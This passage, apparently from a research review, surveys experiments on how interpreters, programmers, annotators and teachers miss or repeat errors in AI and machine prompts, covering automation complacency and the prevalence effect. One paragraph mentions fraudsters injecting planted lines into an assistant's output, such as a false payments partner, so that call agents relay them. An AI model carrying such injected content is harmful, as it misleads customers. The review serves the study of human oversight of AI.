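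In experiments, full transcripts also improved interpreting on average. For *Automatic subtitles increase accuracy and decrease cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting*, Li and Chmiel (2024) had 23 professionals interpret a speech without subtitles and with subtitles that were 100%, 95%, 90% or 80% precise. Subtitles made the interpreting more accurate, and the results suggested that precision should be at least 90%. The professionals looked at the subtitles more than at the speaker at every level of precision.

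With trainees, the gains have been smaller or have come with drawbacks. *Automatic live captioning in simultaneous interpreting* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 trainees interpreted better with live captions than without any text, but not as well as with the text of the speech. *The function of ASR-generated live transcription in simultaneous interpreting* (Wang, Wang and Yuan, 2025) cites an experiment in which live transcripts raised trainees' average scores from 58.95 to 63.33. In interviews conducted for that paper, most trainees said the transcript was helpful and reduced their errors on numbers, names and terms, but some had trouble dividing their attention between the text and the speaker.

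Transcripts can help even when they contain many errors, at least if the interpreter has time to read them. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, Tan, Orăsan and Braun (2025) tested four trainees on recorded conversations between a doctor and a patient. Between 15% and 20% of the words in the transcripts of the doctor's speech were wrong, yet the trainees interpreted better with them than without. However, the recording paused after each utterance, so the trainees could read the transcript before they spoke, which simultaneous interpreters do not have time to do.

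### How long an interpreter can wait

Fantinuoli and Montecchio measured how late a prompt can arrive and still be useful. Eight students interpreted a seven-minute speech from English into Italian. The researchers replaced each of the speech's 25 numbers with a beep and showed the number on a screen one to five seconds later, increasing the delay as the speech went on.

With delays of up to three seconds, the students got 97% to 99% of the numbers right. At four and five seconds they got 93% and 95% right, but interpreted the rest of the sentence less well. They correctly named the thing the number described every time at three seconds and 86% of the time at five. They stumbled over about 6% of the numbers at three seconds and 26% at four. The researchers concluded that interpreters can manage a delay of two seconds without loss and three without major disruption.

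A delay that is tolerable in this sense lets the interpreter say the number fluently, but may not leave time to check it. Interpreters typically trail the speaker by about three seconds, so when a prompt arrives after three seconds, they have to say the number immediately. The students also had nothing to check the prompts against, because a beep replaced each number in the speech. This makes them more like someone reading out an AI's answer than like ordinary interpreters. They passed on nearly everything shown on the screen, which counted as success because every prompt was correct.

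Working software can be slower and less regular. Russello and Carbutto tested a commercial tool whose delay averaged 4.2 seconds, with a median of 2.67 and a maximum of 18.75. A prompt that arrives 18 seconds late is worse than no prompt, because by then the speaker has moved on to other numbers.

Interpreters can lose track of the speech while waiting for a prompt. In *Usability research for interpreter-centred technology*, Frittella (2023) tested SmarTerp, a tool that lists names, terms and numbers in three columns about two seconds after the speaker says them. Eight of the ten professionals in the main test thought this was too slow. Some kept translating what they had already understood and added each item when it appeared. Others waited for the item before starting the sentence and generally did worse in dense passages, often making mistakes in the second or third sentence.

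### When the screen is wrong

Frittella ran two tests that are especially informative because the tool made mistakes while professionals were using it. The speech they interpreted from English into Italian was about the African economy and full of numbers, names and terms. In the first test, five interpreters used an early version of SmarTerp, which displayed five items wrongly and left out three that it should have shown. In the second, ten other interpreters, each with at least ten years' experience, used a corrected version, which left out one number.

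Russello and Carbutto also used software that made mistakes. Of the 64 numbers in their speech, the tool displayed 51 correctly, displayed five wrongly and missed eight. Eight students used it. In the table, a case is one interpreter facing one faulty or missing prompt.

| Test | Fault | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frittella, five professionals | Wrong item displayed | 25 | 11 without a problem, 12 serious errors, 1 omission, 1 minor problem |
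| Frittella, five professionals | Item missing from the screen | 15 | 1 without a problem, 14 omissions |
| Frittella, ten professionals | Number missing from the screen | 10 | 3 apparently without a problem, 6 omissions, 1 error |
| Russello and Carbutto, eight students | Wrong number displayed | 40 | No separate count |
| Russello and Carbutto, eight students | Number missing from the screen | 64 | No separate count |

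The professionals therefore made a serious error in about half of the cases where the screen was wrong, but in only 15 of the 185 cases (8%) where an item on the screen was correct. The gap is large, although the comparison isn't quite fair because some passages were harder than others whatever the screen showed.

It is harder to say how many wrong prompts the interpreters repeated, because Frittella sorted the 12 errors by their effect on the meaning. They include cases where an interpreter read out the wrong item and others where the wrong item confused the interpreter. For example, the tool displayed the 58,000 tons of nickel as "58.00.00". Two of the five interpreters gave an impossible figure; one of them said 58 million tons, though the world produces about 2.5 million a year. Two attached the figure to the wrong thing, and one summarised the sentence. None of them got it right, although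 all five had heard the speaker say "58,000" and the digits on the screen were visibly garbled.

The 11 cases without a problem all came from the other four wrong items. The interpreters presumably trusted their ears or their own knowledge there, which is what a reviewer should do. If these cases count as detections, the hit rate is 44%, or 48% if the omission also counts. With only five people and five items, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

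Russello and Carbutto counted errors by type instead of by prompt. Students with the software got the order of magnitude wrong 16 times, for example by saying thousands instead of millions. This nearly always happened when the software's transcription was faulty or incomplete. Students without the software made ten such errors, so the difficulty of the numbers was also part of the cause. When the tool displayed 11.274 million as "11.2 174 million", some students sensibly rounded it to "11 million", but another said "174 million".

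Copying also occurred in the experiment by Defrancq and Fantinuoli, which Frittella cites as showing that users may repeat the tool's errors without noticing. The tool's precision was 96% and the group was small, so there can't have been many wrong numbers to copy, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often copying happens.

### When the screen is blank

Missing prompts had an even more consistent effect than wrong ones. In the first SmarTerp test, the speaker listed the minerals praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. The tool displayed only the first and third, and all five interpreters left out dysprosium. An unaided interpreter might well miss dysprosium too, but would not catch the other two so reliably. One of the five said afterwards that she had stopped listening to numbers because she expected the tool to supply them.

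The interpreters had begun to treat the screen as a list of what mattered in the speech, which is a different failure of review from passing on a false statement. An agent whose AI assistant leaves out a refund condition could make the same mistake, and would find it harder to notice because no speaker states the condition aloud.

A screen can also mislead interpreters when every item on it is accurate but one is out of date. In the second test, the speaker moved from Madagascar's nickel to Namibia's diamonds. The tool displayed the new number but not the words "diamond production", and "nickel" was still highlighted from the previous sentence. Six of the ten interpreters got the Namibian figure wrong, including at least one who reported 2.52 million of nickel.

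### Looking instead of listening

Conference interpreters have a professional rule that when text and speech conflict, they should follow the speech, since speakers often depart from their scripts. In *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska tested whether interpreters obey this rule. They gave 24 professionals a speech together with its text, in which certain numbers, names and other words differed from what the speaker said. The interpreters tended to follow the text.

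These conflicts model a plausible false prompt better than "58.00.00" does, because nothing about the written word looked wrong. Chmiel and colleagues offer two explanations. People may give priority to what they see when sights and sounds compete, which is known as the Colavita effect. Or the interpreters may have chosen the text on purpose because it seemed safer. In the second case, they noticed the conflict but resolved it the wrong way. The result therefore doesn't show that they failed to detect the conflict, although the audience would hear the wrong word either way.

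The interpreters' mistakes with names in the second SmarTerp test also suggest that they were reading more than listening. They mispronounced 30 of 70 names, although the speaker had just pronounced each one. Nine of the ten interpreters got the name of the Rwandan minister Soraya Hakuziyaremye wrong. Four referred to "Ms Giovanie Biha" as a man, although the speaker had said "Ms". One interpreter said that she normally imitates the sound of an unfamiliar name, but had looked at the tool instead and struggled to read it.

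Interpreters do not always follow the screen. Wang and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which trainees sometimes looked away from live captions that conflicted with the speech. In the first SmarTerp test, one of the five professionals deliberately ignored prompts when he had lost the meaning of a sentence, and summarised it instead. He knew the most of the five about how speech recognition works, and said he would want to use the tool on several assignments before trusting it.

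### Rejecting a correct prompt

A reviewer also has to leave correct prompts alone. The speaker in the SmarTerp tests gave Africa's gross domestic product as 3.42 trillion dollars. The tool displayed "trillion" as *bilione*, the correct but rare Italian word, which looks like the English "billion". Six of the ten interpreters in the second test said *miliardi*, the Italian for billions, which made the figure a thousand times too small. Two of them had first said the correct word and then changed it. One blamed the tool for getting the number wrong.

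These six heard the right number and saw it on the screen. They apparently noticed something odd, judged it and acted on it within seconds, but got the answer wrong. Frittella suggests that correcting the tool left them no attention to consider whether 3.42 billion dollars was plausible for Africa. A single unusual word isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, but it shows that encouraging people to overrule a prompt can itself lead to errors.

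### No time to doubt

The interpreters Frittella interviewed explained why they rarely questioned the tool. One described seeing a prompt, starting to read it out, and only then considering whether it was plausible. By then she had committed to the tool's version and had no time to add her own. Another said she hadn't had time to examine the prompts and wondered what would have happened if they had been wrong.

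Some interpreters thought that checking the prompts would defeat the tool's purpose. One compared the tool to satellite navigation, which is pointless unless the driver trusts it. She added that she already knows the terms in her own glossary, so she looks at the tool only for terms she doesn't know, and she can't judge those. At least two of the five interpreters in the first test praised the tool's help in passages where they had made serious errors.

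The professional interpreters could hear the original, yet they made mistakes about half of the time when an item on the screen was wrong. This might seem to imply that people using live assistance would do even worse, since most of them have no original to compare with the prompt.

A call agent's job is easier in one respect, though, because the agent can sometimes finish reading a line before starting to speak. A conference speaker doesn't wait for the interpreter, who must keep listening to new sentences while judging the prompt. The original speech gives the interpreter something to check the prompt against but also takes up much of their attention, and no experiment here separated the two effects. The best guess is that an agent who knows the subject and can pause would catch more errors than these interpreters did, and one who doesn't know the subject would catch fewer, however long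 the pause.

### Preparation and the boothmate

Interpreters have long guarded against errors, without depending on the speaker, by studying the subject beforehand and building a glossary. According to Desmet and colleagues, interpreters in one experiment made 53% to 68% fewer errors on numbers and names when they had the text of the speech in the booth, and were most accurate when they also had time to prepare it. Preparation gives interpreters something to check a machine prompt against. Participants in the SmarTerp tests could not prepare for the speech, and several said this was why they needed the tool so much.

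Interpreters normally work in pairs and swap every 20 to 30 minutes, before tiredness makes their work much worse. The resting interpreter, called the boothmate, can write down numbers and look up terms. Because the boothmate listens without speaking, they have more attention to spare for noticing errors.

Russello and Carbutto had eight students interpret a speech about European employment with a boothmate, a fellow student who wrote down the numbers, and eight others interpret it with software. They reported error rates of 55.6% with a boothmate and 50% with the software. But their breakdown by type lists 249 errors for the boothmate group and 257 for the software group, which doesn't fit those rates and would put the boothmate group slightly ahead. The two groups seem to have done about equally badly. Listeners found both groups equally easy to understand, with an average score of 3.375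 out of 6, but the software group's pauses bothered them a little more.

The experiment compared two ways of getting a number onto a page or screen. The boothmates, who were also students, were told to write down numbers and do nothing else. They didn't judge what the interpreter said, so the result doesn't show that software can replace a colleague in that role.

The professionals in the SmarTerp tests liked that the software doesn't get tired, leave for coffee or take offence when they ignore it. Three of the five in the first test said they would trust it more than a colleague. But some pointed out that an experienced colleague can choose the right term for the context and can help when the interpreter has lost the meaning of a passage. Those in the second test said that if they had both, they would take most of their prompts from the software and keep the colleague as a backup, to check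 the software's accuracy and whether the interpretation made sense.

That would give the checking to someone who isn't speaking, although none of these experiments measured how many wrong prompts a boothmate would catch. The trend may be away from this arrangement, since many interpreters now work remotely, often without a colleague in the same room. Russello and Carbutto present software as a way to fill that gap, but an interpreter who uses it this way gets prompts without having the person best placed to question them.

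Field tests of these tools have just begun. Frittella, Prandi and Rodríguez (2025), in *How usable are CAI tools in professional interpreting settings?*, had six experienced interpreters use SmarTerp in "dummy" booths during a real meeting at the European Patent Office. The speech was fast, unscripted and very technical. The researchers concluded that the speech recogniser needs tailoring to such material and that interpreters need training to use the tool well. The professionals in the earlier SmarTerp tests took an online course beforehand, which lasted about 90 minutes and included a practice speech. It taught them where items would appear and how late, but not what to do when an item was wrong.

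## How often people miss errors when they review AI output

People who use AI with no audience waiting describe the same habit as the interpreter who left the numbers to SmarTerp. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

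### Why checking declines

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it is usually right. It is often a reasonable way to save effort. Suppose a call agent takes five seconds to check a line and catches every error in the lines they check. If one line in 20 is wrong, the agent finds an error for every 100 seconds of checking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding each error takes about 83 minutes, which the agent could have spent helping customers.

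The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related term, automation bias, for relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. While a complacent agent doesn't look up the refund rule, a biased one may look it up, see 14 days, and still say 40 days because the system seems more likely to be right.

The classic experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks while software monitored four gauges. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. The software corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to notice each one it missed.

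For half of the participants, the software was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 for the others. For the remaining half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups started out catching a similar share of the malfunctions the software missed, but the group with the alternating software was soon catching more than 80% of them, while the group with the constant software caught far fewer. When the software shut down for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the constant software improved but still did not catch up.

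Surprisingly, people whose software consistently missed seven malfunctions per block were no more watchful than those whose software consistently missed two. The researchers think people make up their minds early about a machine that behaves consistently, then stop paying attention to it. However, each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people and found that the same gap between software with constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently with either kind. People in these experiments therefore became complacent only when they had something else to do, and users of live assistance always have a conversation, call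 or speech to attend to.

### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, even when no machine is helping. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in pictures a little like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

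In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
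| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Among people who could not correct their answers, false alarms fell as misses rose. Their error rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, so they apparently became more inclined to answer "no tool" but no worse at telling tools from other objects. The close match in d′ is partly luck, because the false-alarm rates come from only a handful of errors.

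Among people who could correct themselves, prevalence no longer had a statistically reliable effect. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. A call agent can't take back a line once the customer has heard it.

*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also lists airport screeners and drivers among those affected by rarity. Fleck and Mitroff had earlier doubted that rarity causes many misses in radiology, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray instead of under three. They cited a 2003 experiment that found no reliable effect of prevalence on radiologists.

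People seem to miss extremely rare items even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People do better when they know exactly what they are looking for. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. An agent who reviews an assistant's lines is looking for anything that might be wrong, a target that is broader than any category in that experiment and probably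 rarer.

Reviewers may miss errors partly because they are bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Reviewing AI output in real time can also combine rare errors with monotonous work.

All of these experiments used pictures, and the effect is less certain to apply to checking a machine's work. In the flight simulation, people were no better at catching failures when there were seven per block than when there were two. But both rates are high compared with a good assistant's, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when failures are very rare.

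### How many errors get through

A lower hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach the customer. The number depends on how many errors there were to begin with:

errors passed = items × prevalence × (1 − hit rate)

Suppose an assistant gives an agent 1,000 lines, of which 5% are wrong, and the agent catches 80% of the errors. The agent passes on 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 errors. The company then replaces the assistant with a more accurate one, and the agent relaxes and catches only 50%. These are invented figures for how that might turn out:

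| Assistant | Lines | Prevalence | Hit rate | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Much more accurate | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| Slightly more accurate | 1,000 | 3% | 50% | 15 |
| Much more accurate, but used three times as much | 3,000 | 1% | 50% | 15 |

For the same number of lines, fewer errors get through if the prevalence of errors falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. The much more accurate assistant makes a fifth as many errors and the agent misses two and a half times as large a share of them, so half as many reach customers. The slightly more accurate assistant doesn't reduce errors enough to make up for the agent relaxing.

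If an agent misses 20% of errors, complacency can raise that share at most fivefold, to 100%. So if a new assistant makes less than a fifth as many errors as the old one, fewer will get through even if the agent stops checking altogether. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment also suggests that people miss fewer tools in total when tools are rarer. Without corrections, they would miss 50 per 1,000 pictures at the highest prevalence but only about six at the lowest.

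The hit rate can also fall even if the agent checks just as carefully. Suppose the original assistant makes 40 obvious errors, of which the agent catches 95%, and ten subtle ones, of which the agent catches 20%. The agent misses two obvious errors and eight subtle ones, so the overall hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If a better assistant makes only the ten subtle errors, the agent still misses eight, and the hit rate falls to 20%. The number of errors customers hear drops only from ten to eight, although the assistant makes a fifth as many.

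When content is injected, the number of anomalies no longer depends on the AI's accuracy, because a fraudster decides how many to plant. If 20 planted lines reach an agent who catches 80% of them, four get through, compared with ten if the agent has relaxed and catches only 50%. A more accurate assistant could therefore protect customers better from accidental errors while leaving them more exposed to fraud. The formula also counts every error equally, although sending a customer to a false payments partner does far more harm than quoting a refund date that is off by a day.

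### Reviewers who don't have to speak

Several recent experiments measured which errors people catch when they can reread the AI's output and don't have to say anything. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic programming skills work with an AI coding agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent. They then tested different displays of the agent's work on two more groups of 12.

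*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to reconsider a mark that they were led to believe came from either an AI or a colleague.

| Experiment | Errors | What people missed | Confidence |
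|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Planted defects in code that passed automatic checks | 43 of 71 defects left unfixed (61%) | 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The agent's own mistakes on web tasks | 16 of 31 completed attempts were wrong (52%) | In a later test, a new display made people more confident when they missed an error |
| Beck and colleagues | Planted wrong digits, wrong year or category, and breaches of the rules | 18% of wrong digits, about 23% of wrong years or categories, 69% of rule breaches | None reported |
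| Goulas and colleagues | A planted mark that was three points out of ten too low or too high | With the AI label, marks were still off by 1.6 points on average (too low) or 1.8 (too high) | None reported |

The figures show that people with time to think often miss errors, and that the share they miss depends heavily on the error. The figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a general miss rate.

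### Looking in the wrong place

The programmers in the coding experiment were mostly trying to check the agent's code. Each did six short Python programming tasks and had to get the code through a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned them that code could pass without meeting every requirement. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it failed the checks, with a comment explaining the fault. The programmers readily recognised those failures. In the other two tasks, the code had a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. In one of these, the code was supposed to work out what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

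The researchers traced how far the programmers got with each silent defect:

| Where the review stopped | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The person checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested for a plausible fault, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| The person's test exposed the defect, but the person did not realise it | 5 |
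| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Complacency alone explains only the first row, and perhaps some of the second. In most cases, people did something that felt like checking but could not have revealed the defect. In the refund task, a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

Programmers with more knowledge resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How often people used AI agents made no reliable difference. Success varied even more between defects, with people resolving 75% of the cases in the refund task and 8% in the hardest one. Those who succeeded spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who failed, but part of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect.

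People's confidence gave almost no warning that they had left a defect unfixed. It averaged 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 3.9 to 4.1 when they had not. Seeing their results halfway through barely changed their confidence, although they resolved more defects afterwards (51% against 28%).

An obvious failure may make people more careful for a while. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success can be enough to restore trust.

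The browser agent caused similar problems, although nobody had planted its mistakes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Another was to order a pizza. In the one failed attempt, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the basket on the screen held only two.

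People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the AI agent had approached the task reasonably. In the last test, a clearer display helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on how often they judged the answer correctly. An assistant that shows a call agent where its answer came from could also lead them to accept a wrong answer, if they treat a sensible-looking source as proof that the answer is right.

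### Errors that people can see and errors they must understand

Beck and colleagues showed reviewers everything they needed on each screen: a table of greenhouse gas emissions, a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the rules for deciding whether the figure was correct. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules.

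Reviewers also rejected correct figures because they didn't understand them. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, because to see why it was right they had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Telling these reviewers to be more suspicious would have helped them catch other errors, but they would probably have rejected even more correct figures.

Overall, reviewers judged 66% to 68% of the figures correctly. This is only modestly better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure, since four of the seven that counted were wrong. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, which is evidence against the idea that people decide early how far to trust a machine. But the reviewers saw only ten tables and had nothing else to do,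 so they had little time or reason to become complacent.

Half of the reviewers had to correct any figure they rejected. They missed more errors than the other reviewers but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Agents using live assistance nearly always have this extra work, because when they reject a suggested line they have to find something else to say.

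Reviewers who disliked AI and automation caught more errors than those who liked them and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas extra information about the patient did. People with expertise and evidence of their own don't automatically defer to a machine, but giving all its predictions little weight doesn't mean they spot the wrong ones.

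### Teachers who could see the right mark

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment had an even easier job. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A student with four correct answers deserved 8, and a student with one deserved 2. If every teacher had kept the proposed mark, their marks would have been off by three points on average.

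| Proposed mark | Remaining distance if a colleague gave it | Remaining distance if an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too high | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

In one study, teachers corrected a harsh mark less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The gap left after their corrections was 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too high, the label made no reliable difference. The effect seemed strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

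Most of the remaining error, however, had nothing to do with AI. Teachers left an average of 1.4 points of a harsh error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. A proposed answer influences people no matter who proposes it, so replacing an AI assistant with a human would not solve the problem.

Not all of the remaining points were oversights. Some teachers commented that a fair mark should take account of illness or family circumstances, and a teacher might knowingly be generous to a weak student. Averages also can't show whether most teachers made a partial correction or some made a full one while others made none. But the result means that showing reviewers the right answer is not enough to make them use it.

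### Little time to decide

These reviewers all had more than a few seconds to decide. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

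The system's answers improved people's accuracy in every condition, and most when they had seen the photographs for the shortest time. People who had barely seen the faces had good reason to rely on a system that was usually right. But on average people did worse than the system alone, and when it was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. That drop was not significantly larger after two seconds of viewing than after ten. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment measured the benefits of relying on it much better than the harms.

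Time pressure may affect the size of the errors people accept more than how often they accept them. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate in 38 cases, while the advice corrected a wrong estimate in 29. Time pressure did not clearly increase the number of harmful changes, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of about 28 points under time pressure, against 19 without it. These averages come from only 38 cases, so the difference is suggestive at best.

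*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which people under high time pressure answered faster but detected less. A moderately reliable automated aid did not make up for the loss. Together, the three experiments suggest that time pressure worsens people's own judgement, and that an aid can partly make up for this only if it is accurate. When an accurate aid does make a mistake, a hurried person is less able to catch it.

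### Whether speakers must do worse

Programmers with several minutes and a way to test the code left three in five silent defects unfixed. The same person would almost certainly miss the same error more often as an agent in a live conversation, with two seconds to check the output while talking. These results are not necessarily the best that live assistance could achieve, though, because the people and the errors may differ.

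Errors were also so common in the recent experiments that reviewers probably caught a larger share of them than they would in ordinary use. Two-thirds of the coding tasks, four of the seven figures that counted and every mark contained an error. If a call agent's AI assistant is wrong once in 100 lines, the prevalence effect and complacency should both make the agent less likely to catch the error.

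The inference fails when the errors or the people differ. A person who is talking can catch obvious errors more often than a silent reviewer catches subtle ones. In Baddeley's experiment, talking cut detection of swapped words by about a quarter. Beck and colleagues' reviewers, who worked silently, caught wrong digits 82% of the time and rule breaches 31% of the time. If talking also cut their detection of wrong digits by a quarter, it would fall to about 62%, still twice the rate for rule breaches.

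Reviewers also differ in what they know. The programmers had to work out what might be wrong before they could test for it. An agent who knows the 14-day rule by heart doesn't have to do that, and might well catch "40 days" more often than the programmers caught silent defects, though not every time, as the Moses question shows. A new agent reading out an unfamiliar policy is more like the reviewers who had to spot rule breaches, except that those reviewers had the rules at the bottom of the screen.

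Unlike these reviewers, a live agent can also get help from the customer. A customer who has heard the right figure before may object to "40 days", which alerts the agent that something is wrong, as a failed check did in the coding experiment. But by then the error has already reached the customer, and if the agent behaves like the programmers, they may be more careful only until the assistant next gets something right.

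## People who speak an AI's words in conversation

If a customer objects to "40 days", the agent gets a second chance to catch the error. But listeners may not realise where the odd words come from. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, tested this by having people talk face to face with someone who repeated a chatbot's replies. They called this combination of person and program an echoborg.

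### A chatbot with a human voice

The method came from Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist best known for his experiments on obedience. In the late 1970s, he began feeding lines by radio to people who repeated them to strangers. He called such a pair a cyranoid, after Cyrano de Bergerac, the poet in Edmond Rostand's play who tells a handsome but tongue-tied nobleman how to woo a woman. In one pilot, Milgram spoke through 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers guessed that the children were repeating someone else's words.

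Corti and Gillespie replaced Milgram's hidden human with a chatbot. In their second and third studies, the speaker wore a concealed earpiece and sat about six feet from a participant. A hidden microphone carried the participant's words to a researcher in the next room, who typed them into the chatbot and read its reply into a microphone. The speaker repeated the researcher's words aloud while hearing them through the earpiece. Two people therefore passed on every reply, and participants waited about five seconds for each one.

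Each study compared this arrangement with one in which the chatbot's replies appeared on a screen. All the conversations lasted ten minutes.

| What participants knew | What the researchers counted | Replies on a screen | Replies spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of their two partners was a chatbot | People who correctly picked out the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to | People who thought their partner was pretending | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
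| Nothing about chatbots | People who felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

In the first study, a human voice raised the average rating of how human the chatbot seemed from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but did not help it pass as a person. In the second, every partner was relaying a chatbot's words, but most people who met the speaker in person believed the words were her own.

The third study is the closest to live assistance, because participants thought they were chatting with another volunteer. Only three of the 20 who met a speaker suspected that a machine was involved, but 15 suspected that the speaker was acting or giving scripted answers. As a group, the 20 felt less comfortable than those who read the replies on a screen (3.4 against 5.5 out of 10). People in a laboratory expect tricks, so customers might be less suspicious. Chatbots now make far fewer strange remarks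 than in 2015. A customer who does hear one will probably think that the agent is confused or reading from a script.

### What the speaker noticed

These three studies measured what listeners thought, and they give no figures for how often the speakers noticed an odd reply. In a 1977 list of research topics, Milgram had asked how aware shadowers are of what they repeat. He died in 1984 without publishing an answer.

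*Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015), the doctoral thesis that contains the echoborg studies, includes one speaker's account. Geetha Reddy, a fellow researcher, voiced the chatbot Cleverbot in a series of ten-minute conversations and took notes after each. She found the job harder than she had expected. The chatbot often produced irrelevant or nonsensical remarks, which she had to say with a straight face, and several times she had to hold back laughter. She also noticed that it did not retain what had been said a few turns earlier, so conversations broke down when the other person referred back to it.

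A speaker can judge the words they are given correctly and still relay them. Reddy understood the words well enough to recognise nonsense and replies that didn't fit the conversation, but she said them anyway because that was her role. In a letter, Milgram compared cyranoids, who are told what to say, with the people in his obedience experiments, who were told what to do.

Her account is encouraging about whether speakers notice absurd lines, but it provides little evidence about other lines. She knew the words came from a poor chatbot, didn't have to compose replies, and had several seconds of silence between lines. She also couldn't report the oddities she missed. Most of what Cleverbot said about itself was neither true nor false in any way that mattered, so she had no plausible falsehoods to catch.

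The researchers checked beforehand that the chatbots were unlikely to say anything vulgar, rather than relying on the speaker as a safeguard. Corti advises telling human sources what they must not make a speaker say. In a 1979 grant proposal, Milgram suggested giving speakers more freedom by letting them choose when to add their own thoughts, which would have been much like live assistance. The US National Science Foundation rejected the proposal twice, and there is no clear evidence that he ever ran the study.

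### Whether listeners ask for clarification

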